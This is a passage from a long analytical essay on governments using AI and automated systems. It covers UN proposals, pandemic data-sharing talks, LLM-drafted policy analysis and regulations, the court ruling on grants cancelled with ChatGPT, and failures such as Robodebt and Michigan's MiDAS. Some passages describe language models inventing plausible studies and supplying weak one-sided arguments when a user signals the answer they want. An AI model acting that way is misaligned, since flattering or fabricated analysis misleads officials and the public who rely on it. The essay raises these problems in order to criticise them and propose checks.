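In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's AI Advisory Body made seven recommendations, three of which concern data and capacity. A network of centres would share expertise, computing power and training data with researchers and officials. A global fund would help pay for computers, models and datasets in countries that can't afford them. A data framework would set common standards for AI training data and provide template agreements for sharing it across borders. The body reported that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country.

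These proposals suit weakest-link problems because they address a lack of information and means. They help less when a country has the data but prefers not to share it. The advisory body also recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create both. The panel assesses the technology and the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it, but neither would run AI for member states.

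The talks on pathogens show how conflicting interests can hold up data sharing. The World Health Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but left one annex unfinished. That annex covers the sharing of dangerous pathogens, their genetic sequences, and the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. Countries can't sign and ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to a WHO statement republished in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

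A laboratory can send a pathogen's genetic sequence around the world in minutes, but countries disagree about what the sender should get in return. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want anonymous access to the sequences. Anonymity would make it very hard to force a drug company to share what it made from a sequence, so poorer countries would be handing over data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines.

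A better database could record every download, but the governments disagree about whether it should. They failed to reach consensus in July 2026 and again in September. In November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they recommitted to finishing the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly.

AI systems that track variants or help design vaccines will depend on the terms governments agree for sharing genetic sequences. A country where an outbreak starts may delay sharing a sequence if it expects nothing in return, and the systems would then lack that data.

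### To whom would it answer?

Suppose an international body runs a system that recommends where scarce vaccines should go, and a bad forecast leads it to send a shipment to one country instead of another. The body would probably answer to governments (its "forum", in Bovens's terms), as WHO answers to an assembly of member states. A patient in the country that didn't get the shipment can complain to her own health minister, who has one vote among nearly 200.

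Destination Earth has a shorter chain of accountability for Europeans, because the Commission answers to an elected parliament. But three organisations and more than 100 partners share the work, so a town that receives a faulty projection may struggle to find out who made the mistake. Residents of a town outside the EU that uses the same data can't vote for that parliament.

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) describe the international rules for AI as a patchwork of overlapping arrangements with no central institution, and ask how far these meet even minimal standards of democracy and fairness. The question would be more pressing for an international system that used AI to govern, because its recommendations could affect who gets water or medicine. The UN advisory body proposed an AI office that would report to the Secretary-General,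 which would make the line of responsibility clear but leave the office far removed from voters. It also considered proposing an international AI agency, but decided against it for now.

National governments could keep the final decision and treat the system's output as advice. Parliaments and courts could then hold them responsible in the usual way. But each government could ignore any advice it found burdensome, and the ten countries would be free-riding again. A body that could fine them might end the free-riding, but it would need much stronger accountability than an adviser does, and governments would have to agree to set it up.

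Countries are finding it hard to agree even on who should sit on an advisory group and to whom it should report. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that they were still negotiating both questions for the pathogen system's advisory group in September.

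## What happens when AI does the policy analysis?

Large language models can take minutes to write a policy analysis that collects evidence, sets out options with their costs and recommends one of them. Events may never prove such an analysis wrong, whereas the weather or hospital admissions show within days or weeks whether a forecast was right. The British government uses language models to sort public responses to consultations, and the US Department of Transportation plans to have one draft its regulations.

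### From evidence to draft

Suppose a city has had three very hot summers, and its housing department must advise the mayor on whether to make landlords install cooling in rented flats. An analyst asks a language model to prepare the advice.

The analysis starts with a search for evidence. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) explains that a model generates text that is statistically likely given its training data, so it sounds plausible whether or not it is accurate. The model's reading list may therefore include a study that doesn't exist, with a believable title and the name of a real professor. An invented reference is embarrassing but easy to catch, because somebody can look up every item on the list. A missing study is much harder to notice. Models do well on widely covered subjects, but may do badly on specific facts unless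 somebody supplies the documents. If the best evidence is a report that the city's ambulance service never put online, the list will look complete without it.

Next the model condenses forty studies into two pages. The studies might show that cooling prevents deaths mainly among people over 75. If the summary includes only that "cooling reduces heat deaths", it is true, but the mayor won't learn that a scheme for older tenants would provide most of the benefit at a fraction of the price.

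Ascher warns that how people have written about a problem may shape a model's answer, so the paper will probably list familiar options, such as a legal requirement or a subsidy. It may leave out a ban on cutting off tenants' electricity during a heatwave. As in RAND's housing scenario, an option that isn't on the list has little chance of being chosen.

The costing can hide a political choice. Suppose the requirement costs 50 million now and brings benefits worth 4 million a year for 20 years. Economists usually count later benefits for less, using a discount rate *r*, which makes the benefits worth

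$$4 \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-20}}{r}$$

million today. At a rate of 2% that is about 65 million, and the requirement is worth its cost. At 6% it is about 46 million, and the requirement fails. Both calculations are correct. The rate partly expresses how much the city cares about people who benefit later, and a model that has to produce a total will use some rate whether or not it mentions one.

Finally, the model drafts the recommendation. Suppose the mayor has already promised landlords that there will be no requirement, so the analyst asks for the strongest case against one. Language models generally follow instructions, and Ascher expects them to supply weak but presentable arguments when a user hints at wanting them. Every statement in the paper may be true, even though its reasons played no part in the decision. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law whom Ascher quotes, says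 that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Officials wrote papers like this long before AI, but writing one took days, and somebody might notice along the way that the case was poor.

An official who checks only the references will catch an invented study but miss omitted evidence, an unstated discount rate or a one-sided prompt. To find missing evidence, somebody has to search again without using the model's list of sources. The department can reveal the discount rate by requiring every paper to state its assumptions. Ascher suggests that reviewers should see the prompts, which would show whether the analyst had asked for only one side.

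Ascher also proposes that agencies not use a model where checking its answer takes as much work as doing the analysis from scratch. A lawyer can quickly check whether a model has read one court case correctly, but would struggle to check its claim that a rule is consistent with all the relevant cases. This limit seems right, and it excludes more than it might appear to, because most policy papers depend on the claim that nothing important is missing, which is hard to check for the same reason.

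### Sorting 50,000 responses

Between February and April 2025, a commission reviewing the water industry in England and Wales asked the public for its views. The British government's press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that an AI tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

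*Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, describes how it works. Software processes all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes. Policy officials add, edit or remove themes. A language model then labels each answer with the approved themes that apply, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up, alongside the original answers.

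According to the Independent Water Commission (2025), 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through campaigns run by environmental and activist groups. The commission separately considered 4,146 of these that did not follow its questionnaire, so the tool may have sorted somewhat fewer than 50,000. Many companies, regulators and environmental groups sent long submissions in their own format, and policy experts read each of those individually. The experts can't have read everything else, because 22 hours across 50,000 responses is less than two seconds each, and the commission describes a check on a sample.

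This was still a useful saving, because civil servants shouldn't need to spend weeks sorting thousands of answers to the same campaign survey. It is harder to establish whether the software sorted them properly.

### How accurate is the sorting?

The usual measure is the F1 score. If the tool assigns *m* themes to an answer, a reviewer assigns *h*, and they have *c* in common, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{m+h}$$

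Perfect agreement scores 1. If the tool assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. On the water review, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.76 for an earlier Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures.

The press release gives more prominence to a different comparison, in which Consult agreed with "one or both" human groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This gives the software an advantage, because it had two chances to match a group while each group had one. If agreeing means choosing exactly the same themes, Consult can have matched both groups in at most 55% of cases, so its average agreement with each group was at most 69%. That maximum is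 still higher than 55%, but the gap is half as wide.

The most detailed test used a consultation on disability benefits, where 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers. Consult's agreement score with a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between pairs of reviewers. The Incubator for AI concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process. But the reviewers saw the themes Consult had chosen and changed them if they disagreed, so a reviewer who did nothing counted as agreeing.

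This design also makes it easy for the tool to beat the human benchmark. Suppose Consult assigns theme A to an answer, then one reviewer adds B and another adds C. Each reviewer scores 0.67 against Consult, but they score only 0.5 against each other. The tool scores higher than the benchmark even though both reviewers thought it had missed something. If both had added B, they would have agreed with each other more than with Consult, so the result does suggest that Consult was not repeatedly making the same obvious mistake. But it can't show which themes the reviewers would have assigned on their own.

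The UK transport department tested a similar tool in both ways. Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives these results:

| | Analysts did not see the AI's work | Analysts corrected the AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human analysts' themes that the AI found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for assigning themes | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The gap between the two columns partly reflects their different sets of questions, but some of it probably comes from seeing the AI's answers first, since people tend to go along with a machine's suggestion. The left-hand column better shows what the software can do alone, and there it missed a quarter of the themes that people had found. So the department has staff read a random sample of answers and revise the list of themes before the AI assigns them.

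Neither evaluation had perfect human answers to compare against. The Department for Transport admits that experts legitimately disagree about what a comment means, which makes a score of 1 practically impossible. The Incubator for AI also found that the AI's mistakes moved the common themes by only half a place in the ranking on average. That is probably good enough for a minister who only wants to know what most people complained about.

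### The letter that only one person wrote

However, a consultation is not a vote. If one engineer writes to point out that a proposed rule would make a common type of valve dangerous, that letter matters more than a thousand that say "please act".

Consult typically errs by missing themes. In the disability test, reviewers added 19,047 themes that it had left out and removed 6,498 that it had wrongly assigned. The Incubator for AI interprets this as a sign that people are more inclined than the software to include a theme. The ranking test excluded every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, to stop tiny changes in frequency from producing large jumps in rank. This is statistically sensible, but it means the test gives no information about rare arguments.

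A government most needs software that reads every response when it is looking for arguments that few people make. To learn how common a popular complaint is among 15,000 people, an analyst can read a random sample of 400 answers, which will usually give the share to within five percentage points. But a point raised by only 15 people has about a two-thirds chance of being missing from that sample. A tool that processes all 15,000 answers could find it. The transport department's tool looks for rare themes, called "golden insights", and it would be worth planting some in the answers to test how many it catches.

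The government has published Consult's code, so outsiders can inspect it. To repeat the analysis of the water review, they would also need the answers submitted to the review. A minister told Parliament in October 2025 that it was for the commission to decide whether to publish them (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Water Commission*, 2025).

### Twenty minutes for a draft rule

When AI sorts comments, officials still make the decision and give the reasons for it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation intended to go much further and use Google's Gemini to write regulations. At a demonstration the previous December, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He gave Gemini a topic from the audience, and it produced something that resembled a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that the text of the regulation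 itself seemed to be missing.

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini's part taking no more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, and "We're flooding the zone." The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.

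If an expert needs three weeks to check a draft, cutting the drafting time from a month to 20 minutes increases the number of good rules only until the experts have as many drafts as they can check. After that, the number depends on how many experts there are. Ascher argues that an agency should produce no more AI text than its staff have time to evaluate. But the department was increasing its supply of drafts while losing people who could check them. In the first year of Trump's second term, it had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers.

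Some of this may be salesmanship. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it marketing. But the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished when ProPublica reported on it. Other agencies have since come to notice too:

- The Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to Ascher.
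- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, published in August 2026.
- The housing department and the consumer finance regulator have used a deregulation tool called SweetREX, according to Notice & Comment, a forum of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.
- A student advocacy group alleges in a legal complaint that the Education Department appears to have used AI to review and answer comments, as Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, reports for Public Citizen, a group that opposes all use of AI in rulemaking.

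### Why a court might throw the rule out

An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and then issue the final rule with a preamble that explains its reasons and answers the significant comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges look at whether the agency considered the important evidence and gave reasons that support what it did, not whether they would have chosen the same rule. They generally hold the agency to the reasons it gave at the time.

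Judges read the preamble more closely than any other part of a rule, but one employee recalled that the presenter at the December demonstration called most of what goes into these preambles "word salad". If a preamble cites an invented study, or its answer to the engineer's letter about valves doesn't address the valves, the agency may lose in court even if the rule is good. Its lawyers can't easily fix the problem by offering better reasons after someone has sued.

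Skerry quotes a further worry from Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*. The law treats a written reply as evidence that somebody at the agency thought about the comment. That was reasonable when writing a reply took thought. A language model can now produce 5,000 courteous replies to comments that no official has read, and a judge may have trouble telling them from replies by officials who considered the comments.

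Notice & Comment points out that rulemaking emphasises transparency, while government purchasing law emphasises quick commercial deals that often include no thorough audit. An agency could therefore buy a tool from a contractor under terms that prevent the agency from explaining how the tool selected rules for repeal.

### "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT"

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a May 2026 federal court ruling on officials who adopted a chatbot's reasons wholesale. In 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants based on the answers.

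ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum hoped to create an "inclusive" experience. ChatGPT's entire analysis of a study of the plastics industry was "#DEI". It also flagged a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which a white mob murdered Black citizens of Louisiana in 1873, because the massacre had affected Black civil rights.

The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT was only context and did not taint the final decisions. The court summarized this argument as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. The court found that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection.

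This was a constitutional case about grants, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a regulation drafted with AI. The chat log also made discrimination unusually easy to prove, and officials who want to hide their motives will write more careful prompts. But the court's answer fits Bovens's definition, under which a program can't be held accountable. It would be odd if an agency could avoid responsibility for a safety rule with an argument that failed for a museum grant.

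### Leading questions and identical advice

The words "at all" probably caused much of the damage in that case, because almost any historical subject relates to diversity in some way. A policy analyst's wording can slant a paper just as much by accident. Asking "What are the risks of making landlords install cooling?" is likely to produce a different paper from asking "How could the city protect tenants from heat?" Ascher also notes that a model may gradually start treating the user's assumptions as established fact.

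A department can test for this by giving a model the same evidence several times, stating in half the runs that the reader favours the requirement and in the other half that the reader opposes it. If the recommendation changes with the reader's stated view, it is reflecting the department's own opinion. Ascher recommends instructing models to give the main counterarguments before reaching a conclusion, and running important questions more than once because chance affects each answer.

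Ascher takes agreement between several runs as a reason for more confidence. Agreement does make chance errors less likely, but it doesn't rule out a slant that comes from the training data. If the data contain a hundred articles in favour of subsidies and two in favour of painting roofs white, ten runs may all recommend subsidies, and the last nine add almost no evidence to the first.

The same problem could spread between governments. Suppose any one analyst has a 20% chance of missing the best option. If ten cities each employ their own analyst and the mistakes are independent, at least one city will almost certainly find the option, and the others can copy it. If all ten use the same model, which also has a 20% chance of missing the option and gives every city the same result, there is a 20% chance that no city finds it. Real analysts read the same journals and often make the same mistakes,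 so the actual difference would be smaller. But cities that saved money by sharing a model might still lose some of the variety that lets them learn from each other.

### What human analysts get wrong

Analysing consultations without AI has problems too. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and the Incubator for AI estimates that analysing them takes hundreds of thousands of hours. The transport department says that sorting the comments can take months and usually takes more than half of a consultation's budget. Human teams often base their list of themes on only 100 to 200 responses, and in large consultations they sometimes never read the rest. In the disability test, two reviewers given the same answer and suggested themes made identical choices only 65% of the time.

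People also leave out inconvenient studies, hide assumptions in spreadsheets and write justifications for decisions that a minister has already made. Ascher rightly notes that senior officials have always had to supervise juniors who make mistakes. A model may even help with some of these faults, because officials can use it at any hour to find objections to a proposal, and it has no career that raising them could damage.

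The comparison with a junior is imperfect. A manager who has worked with someone for two years knows where that person tends to make mistakes. The person can also explain the next day what they meant, and writes slowly enough for the manager to keep up.

A good experiment could settle much of the argument. A government could take sixty real policy questions and assign each at random to a team that uses AI or one that doesn't, with the same deadline and budget, including time spent checking. Judges who didn't know which team had written a paper would look up its references, search for missing evidence, and note whether its assumptions, such as the discount rate, were stated. The government could also tell half the teams in each group in advance what the minister hoped to hear, to see which group was swayed more.

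For public comments, Ascher suggests running models on the records of past rulemakings and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis. A better test would use cases where a court later ruled that the agency had ignored an important comment, and check whether the model finds that comment. But if the ruling is in the model's training data, the model may already contain the answer, just as Google's first flu forecasts benefited from figures that nobody had at the time. The fairest test would use a consultation that has just closed. The agency and the people running the model would each submit a list of important comments before seeing the other's, and somebody would have to read every response to find what both had missed.

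## How did past failures of automated government come to light?

Most of the AI systems described so far are too new for a court or an inquiry to have examined their mistakes. Benefit agencies and an exam regulator automated earlier, and investigators have studied four of their failures in detail. These cases are useful evidence about which checks work, but they can't show how often such failures happen, because inquiries cover only the errors that someone noticed.

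### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover social security payments that people had supposedly received in error. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023. According to its overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), officials had long compared what recipients said they earned with what employers told the tax office. Staff used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves. If they didn't, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and used the result to calculate a debt. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week.

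The law tied each benefit payment to what the person actually earned in that fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other 13, claiming benefit only while out of work. Averaging the year's A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 without a job.

To see the size of the false debt, take a simplified benefit that pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. Someone with no earnings should get the full A$500. On imaginary earnings of A$1,000, the same person should get only 500 − 0.5 × 800 = A$100. The system therefore finds an overpayment of A$400 in each fortnight on benefit:

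$$\text{false debt} = 13 \times (500 - 100) = 5{,}200$$

The person owes nothing, but Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$5,720. The error doesn't cancel out over the year, because the person claimed no benefit while working and so has no underpayment to offset it. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

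People could disprove a debt with payslips, but some needed payslips from five years earlier, and the department's website had told them to keep theirs for six months. The debt notices didn't explain how the debts were calculated. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Royal Commission found the policy had resulted in at least three known suicides.

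### Five years of warnings

Lawyers in the social services department warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later left out the word "averaging" and claimed that no new legislation was needed. In December 2016 the main body for Australian welfare charities wrote to the minister explaining why the method produced false debts, and the press was reporting many examples. ANU Reporter quotes Professor Whiteford, who later analysed the data for the Royal Commission, on his reaction in 2017: "they can't possibly have done that".

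Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave his first Robodebt ruling in March 2017. According to the Royal Commission's count, reported in the Canberra Times, the tribunal was not satisfied by income averaging in 431 cases and accepted it in 114. But the department corrected the individual files and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The 545 cases also amount to only about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt, so almost all the debts would have stood even if every appellant had won.

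The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, probably did more harm with his weak investigation of Robodebt than if he had not investigated at all. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that cited no law, and when he asked about the 2014 warning, they gave him an explanation that the Royal Commission found to be untrue. His April 2017 report concluded that Robodebt raised accurate debts from the available information. Ministers then used the report against critics as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

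Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Then the government's most senior legal adviser said that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration saying the same. Unlike the tribunal's decisions, the declaration was public and concerned the method, so the department could not comply by correcting one file.

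The government refunded the money it had collected and paid another A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, which led to a second settlement in 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million. They can accept a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence of greater losses and wait, possibly until July 2028. In March 2026 an anti-corruption investigation found serious corrupt conduct by two former public servants and cleared the other four people it examined.

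### Michigan's fraud findings

The University of Michigan (2024) traces the state's MiDAS system to the recession that began in 2007. The state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS automatically decided whether people had committed fraud, including on claims up to six years old. According to Michigan Public (2022), it wrongly accused about 40,000 people. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state acknowledged a 93% error rate for findings that no human had reviewed.

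Some of the accused sued in 2015, and the auditor reported on the damage the next year. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of the fraud accusations were upheld on appeal, and that in 2014 the agency failed to notify people properly, so they could not appeal in time. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the 8% figure alone wouldn't prove that 92% of all accusations were false, but the state's own error rate is also close to 92%.

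The auditor had earlier criticised the agency for missing overpayments, and that criticism was part of the pressure that led to MiDAS. Auditors who count only lost money will encourage harsher software, so they have to count false accusations too.

The state returned the money it had taken from people's wages and other assets, but fought their claims for damages until it lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports the settlement's final approval, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. Only about 8,100 people qualified, according to the AI Incident Database, because the settlement excluded anyone whose assets the state had seized before 9 March 2015.

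### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case lasted longer and depended more on people. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters for filling in a form incorrectly, and treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), tens of thousands of parents faced false fraud accusations and repayment demands between 2004 and 2019. Some had to repay all the money they had ever received because of a tiny mistake. NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations* describes a later report that at least 3,532 children were taken from their families because of the resulting financial turmoil.

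Software helped the authority choose which claims to examine but didn't make the final decisions. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes testimony that "someone purposefully made that decision". Unlike his Australian counterpart, the National Ombudsman was right from the start. He had published warnings about the harsh fraud policy since 2010, but the government and parliament did too little about them. The scandal became public in 2018, and a parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority's conduct in December 2020.

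Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in 2024, as DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports. Meanwhile, the finance ministry paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 people who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). That claim is based on seven unnamed sources and internal documents. If it is right, the Dutch made the opposite mistake to Michigan, where a strict cut-off left most victims with no damages. Compensating people quickly and accurately is hard when the agency's own records are part of the problem.

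### Four days in August

England cancelled its A-level exams, which decide university places, in March 2020. The British Educational Research Association explains that the exam regulator, Ofqual, instead took teachers' predicted grades and rankings of their students and adjusted them with an algorithm based on each school's results from the previous three years. The education secretary wanted the overall distribution of grades to be similar to that of earlier years.

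As a simplified example, suppose that a school's ten physics students usually get one A, four Bs and five Cs. If the model predicts the same grades this year, the student whom teachers rank second gets a B even if she deserves an A, because her grade depends on how earlier students did.

Nearly 40% of the grades published on 13 August were lower than the teachers' assessments. Teachers tend to be generous, so many of these reductions may have been fair. But Tes (2021) reports that Ofqual's former chair admitted the regulator had allowed some "obviously wrong" grades, knowing they would have to be corrected on appeal. Students who win an appeal in September may already have lost their university places.

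Tes' *A level results 2020* (2020) describes two warnings that came before England's A-level results. July's International Baccalaureate results drew complaints about an opaque algorithm, and then it emerged that more than a quarter of teacher-assessed grades for Scotland's Highers had changed. England's government dropped the calculated grades on 17 August and gave students their teachers' grades wherever those were higher.

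The correction was probably so fast partly because all the students got their results on the same morning. They could see at once that others had the same complaint, schools could compare the results with the teachers' grades, and universities were about to fill their places. Robodebt recipients, by contrast, opened their letters alone, and many felt like criminals. It may also have mattered that ministers were more afraid of angry parents than of welfare recipients. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations.

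| Case | Who raised the alarm | How long it ran | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, then charities, the press and tribunal members | Over 4 years | Refunds, A$112 million in 2021 and A$475 million in 2026 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | National Ombudsman, from 2010 | About 15 years | At least €30,000 per recognised victim |
| MiDAS | Accused claimants, then the state auditor | Nearly 2 years | Refunds, and US$20 million for about 8,100 people |
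| A-level grades | Students and schools | 4 days | Teachers' grades where higher |

The A-level failure also made it harder to use better models. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) quotes the education secretary's promise to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms" the following year. A health department with a sound forecasting model may have to overcome distrust that the exam regulator created.

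### Simple rules and learned models

Robodebt's main error was a division, the A-level grades came from a statistical formula, and much of the damage in the Netherlands came from a harsh rule that people applied. These cases are still relevant to machine learning because much of what went wrong had nothing to do with how the software calculated, and a department using a neural network could repeat it. Australia's government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so officials had a strong reason to ignore bad news. They made recipients prove their innocence and treated each defeat as a problem with one file.

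A learned model would probably make the errors harder to expose. Critics could explain the fault in Robodebt in one sentence, and a court could reject the whole method. If a neural network wrongly flags ten people, each for a different combination of reasons, they may never realise that they have the same complaint. The model might make fewer mistakes than Robodebt's income averaging did, but somebody would have to compare its results across thousands of people to find out, as researchers did with the American health algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients.

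The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. This would help with a model trained on data, but charities understood Robodebt's error by December 2016 and the scheme still ran for almost three more years. They had no one who could force the department to respond. Some of the commission's other recommendations address this more directly, including a body with the power to audit automated decisions, publication of important tribunal rulings, and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman.

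### When nobody gets a letter

In all four cases, the government sent somebody a decision with their name on it. That person could check it against a payslip or a teacher's grade, then appeal. Appeals were slow and often failed to change the system, but they produced evidence that it was making mistakes.

Nobody receives such a letter when a flood defence is built in the wrong place. Suppose a model puts a town's chance of flooding at 1% a year when it is really 4%, so the government builds the wall elsewhere. The chance that the town stays dry for the next ten years is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, in which case nobody learns of the mistake. If the town does flood, officials can point out that a place with a 1% annual risk has almost a 10% chance of flooding within ten years, so one flood is weak evidence that the model was wrong.

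The error is much easier to find across many towns. If the model gives 100 towns a 1% risk of flooding each year, they should have about 10 floods in total over ten years. If the true risk is 4%, they should have about 40. Towns on the same river flood together, so this evidence is weaker than 100 separate tests would be, but it is still far stronger than any evidence one resident could bring to a tribunal.

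Nobody can identify the people harmed by a failure to detect an outbreak, even afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill, and an alert two weeks earlier would have kept the number to 600. The delay harmed 400 people, but no patient can show that she is one of them.

Some collective harms leave identifiable victims. The thousands of people who sued over the Wivenhoe flood knew whose homes had flooded, but they spent years arguing over how much of the damage better decisions would have prevented, and they lost against the dam's owner.

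Somebody therefore has to look for errors in decisions about flood defences and outbreak alerts without waiting for a complaint. Flint's dig records and the CDC's public scoring of forecasts made this possible because they covered many decisions at once. An auditor of flood defences would need the same kind of record, including the towns the model ranked too low to get a wall.

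## Can a decision delegated to AI be democratically legitimate?

An auditor with such a record for flood defences might find that software has chosen better places for walls than engineers used to. A woman whose town got no wall could accept that finding and still ask who gave the program, or the company that built it, the right to decide. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether pointing to good results answers her question. The disagreement matters most for systems that work well, because people can reject a system that works badly for its poor results alone.

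### The case for delegation

The most direct argument for delegation is that it can prevent harm. Greece's Eva algorithm, by its designers' estimate, identified far more infected travellers than random testing would have. A government that chooses a less effective method because voters find it easier to understand should justify that choice to the people who fall ill as a result.

Human government is also hard to understand. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that the United States has been in a "capability-accountability trap" since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads. Complicated problems need experts, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for judges, legislators and voters to tell whether it decided well. Courts mostly check procedure instead, such as whether the agency gave reasons and answered objections.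 During a case that depended partly on emissions modelling, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The procedure has also become hard to follow. Changing one number in the national limit on fine-particle pollution took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble.

Caputo thinks AI could make government "scrutable", meaning that outsiders could understand why an agency made a decision and who was responsible for it. A legislator could ask a program which assumptions an agency's cost estimate depends on and how the estimate changes without them. In the earlier example of cooling for rented flats, the program might show that the result depends on the discount rate, a detail that a busy councillor could easily miss in a long report.

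He also points out that human experts are black boxes. Psychologists have found that people often can't say accurately what influenced their judgement, so a benefits examiner's written reasons may not be her real ones. And when a court overturns one examiner's decision, the other examiners may carry on as before, whereas a ruling that forces an agency to correct its software improves every later case. But this works only if the agency does correct the software. In Robodebt, the department responded to each defeat by correcting a single file.

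Caputo would require a dossier on each important system, recording its purpose, test results, changes and responsible officials, so that AI-assisted decisions can be reviewed. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. An update that materially changed the results would need a new public process. For example, if an update made a disability system refuse 8% more claims, claimants would face a stricter standard even though no legislator had changed the rule.

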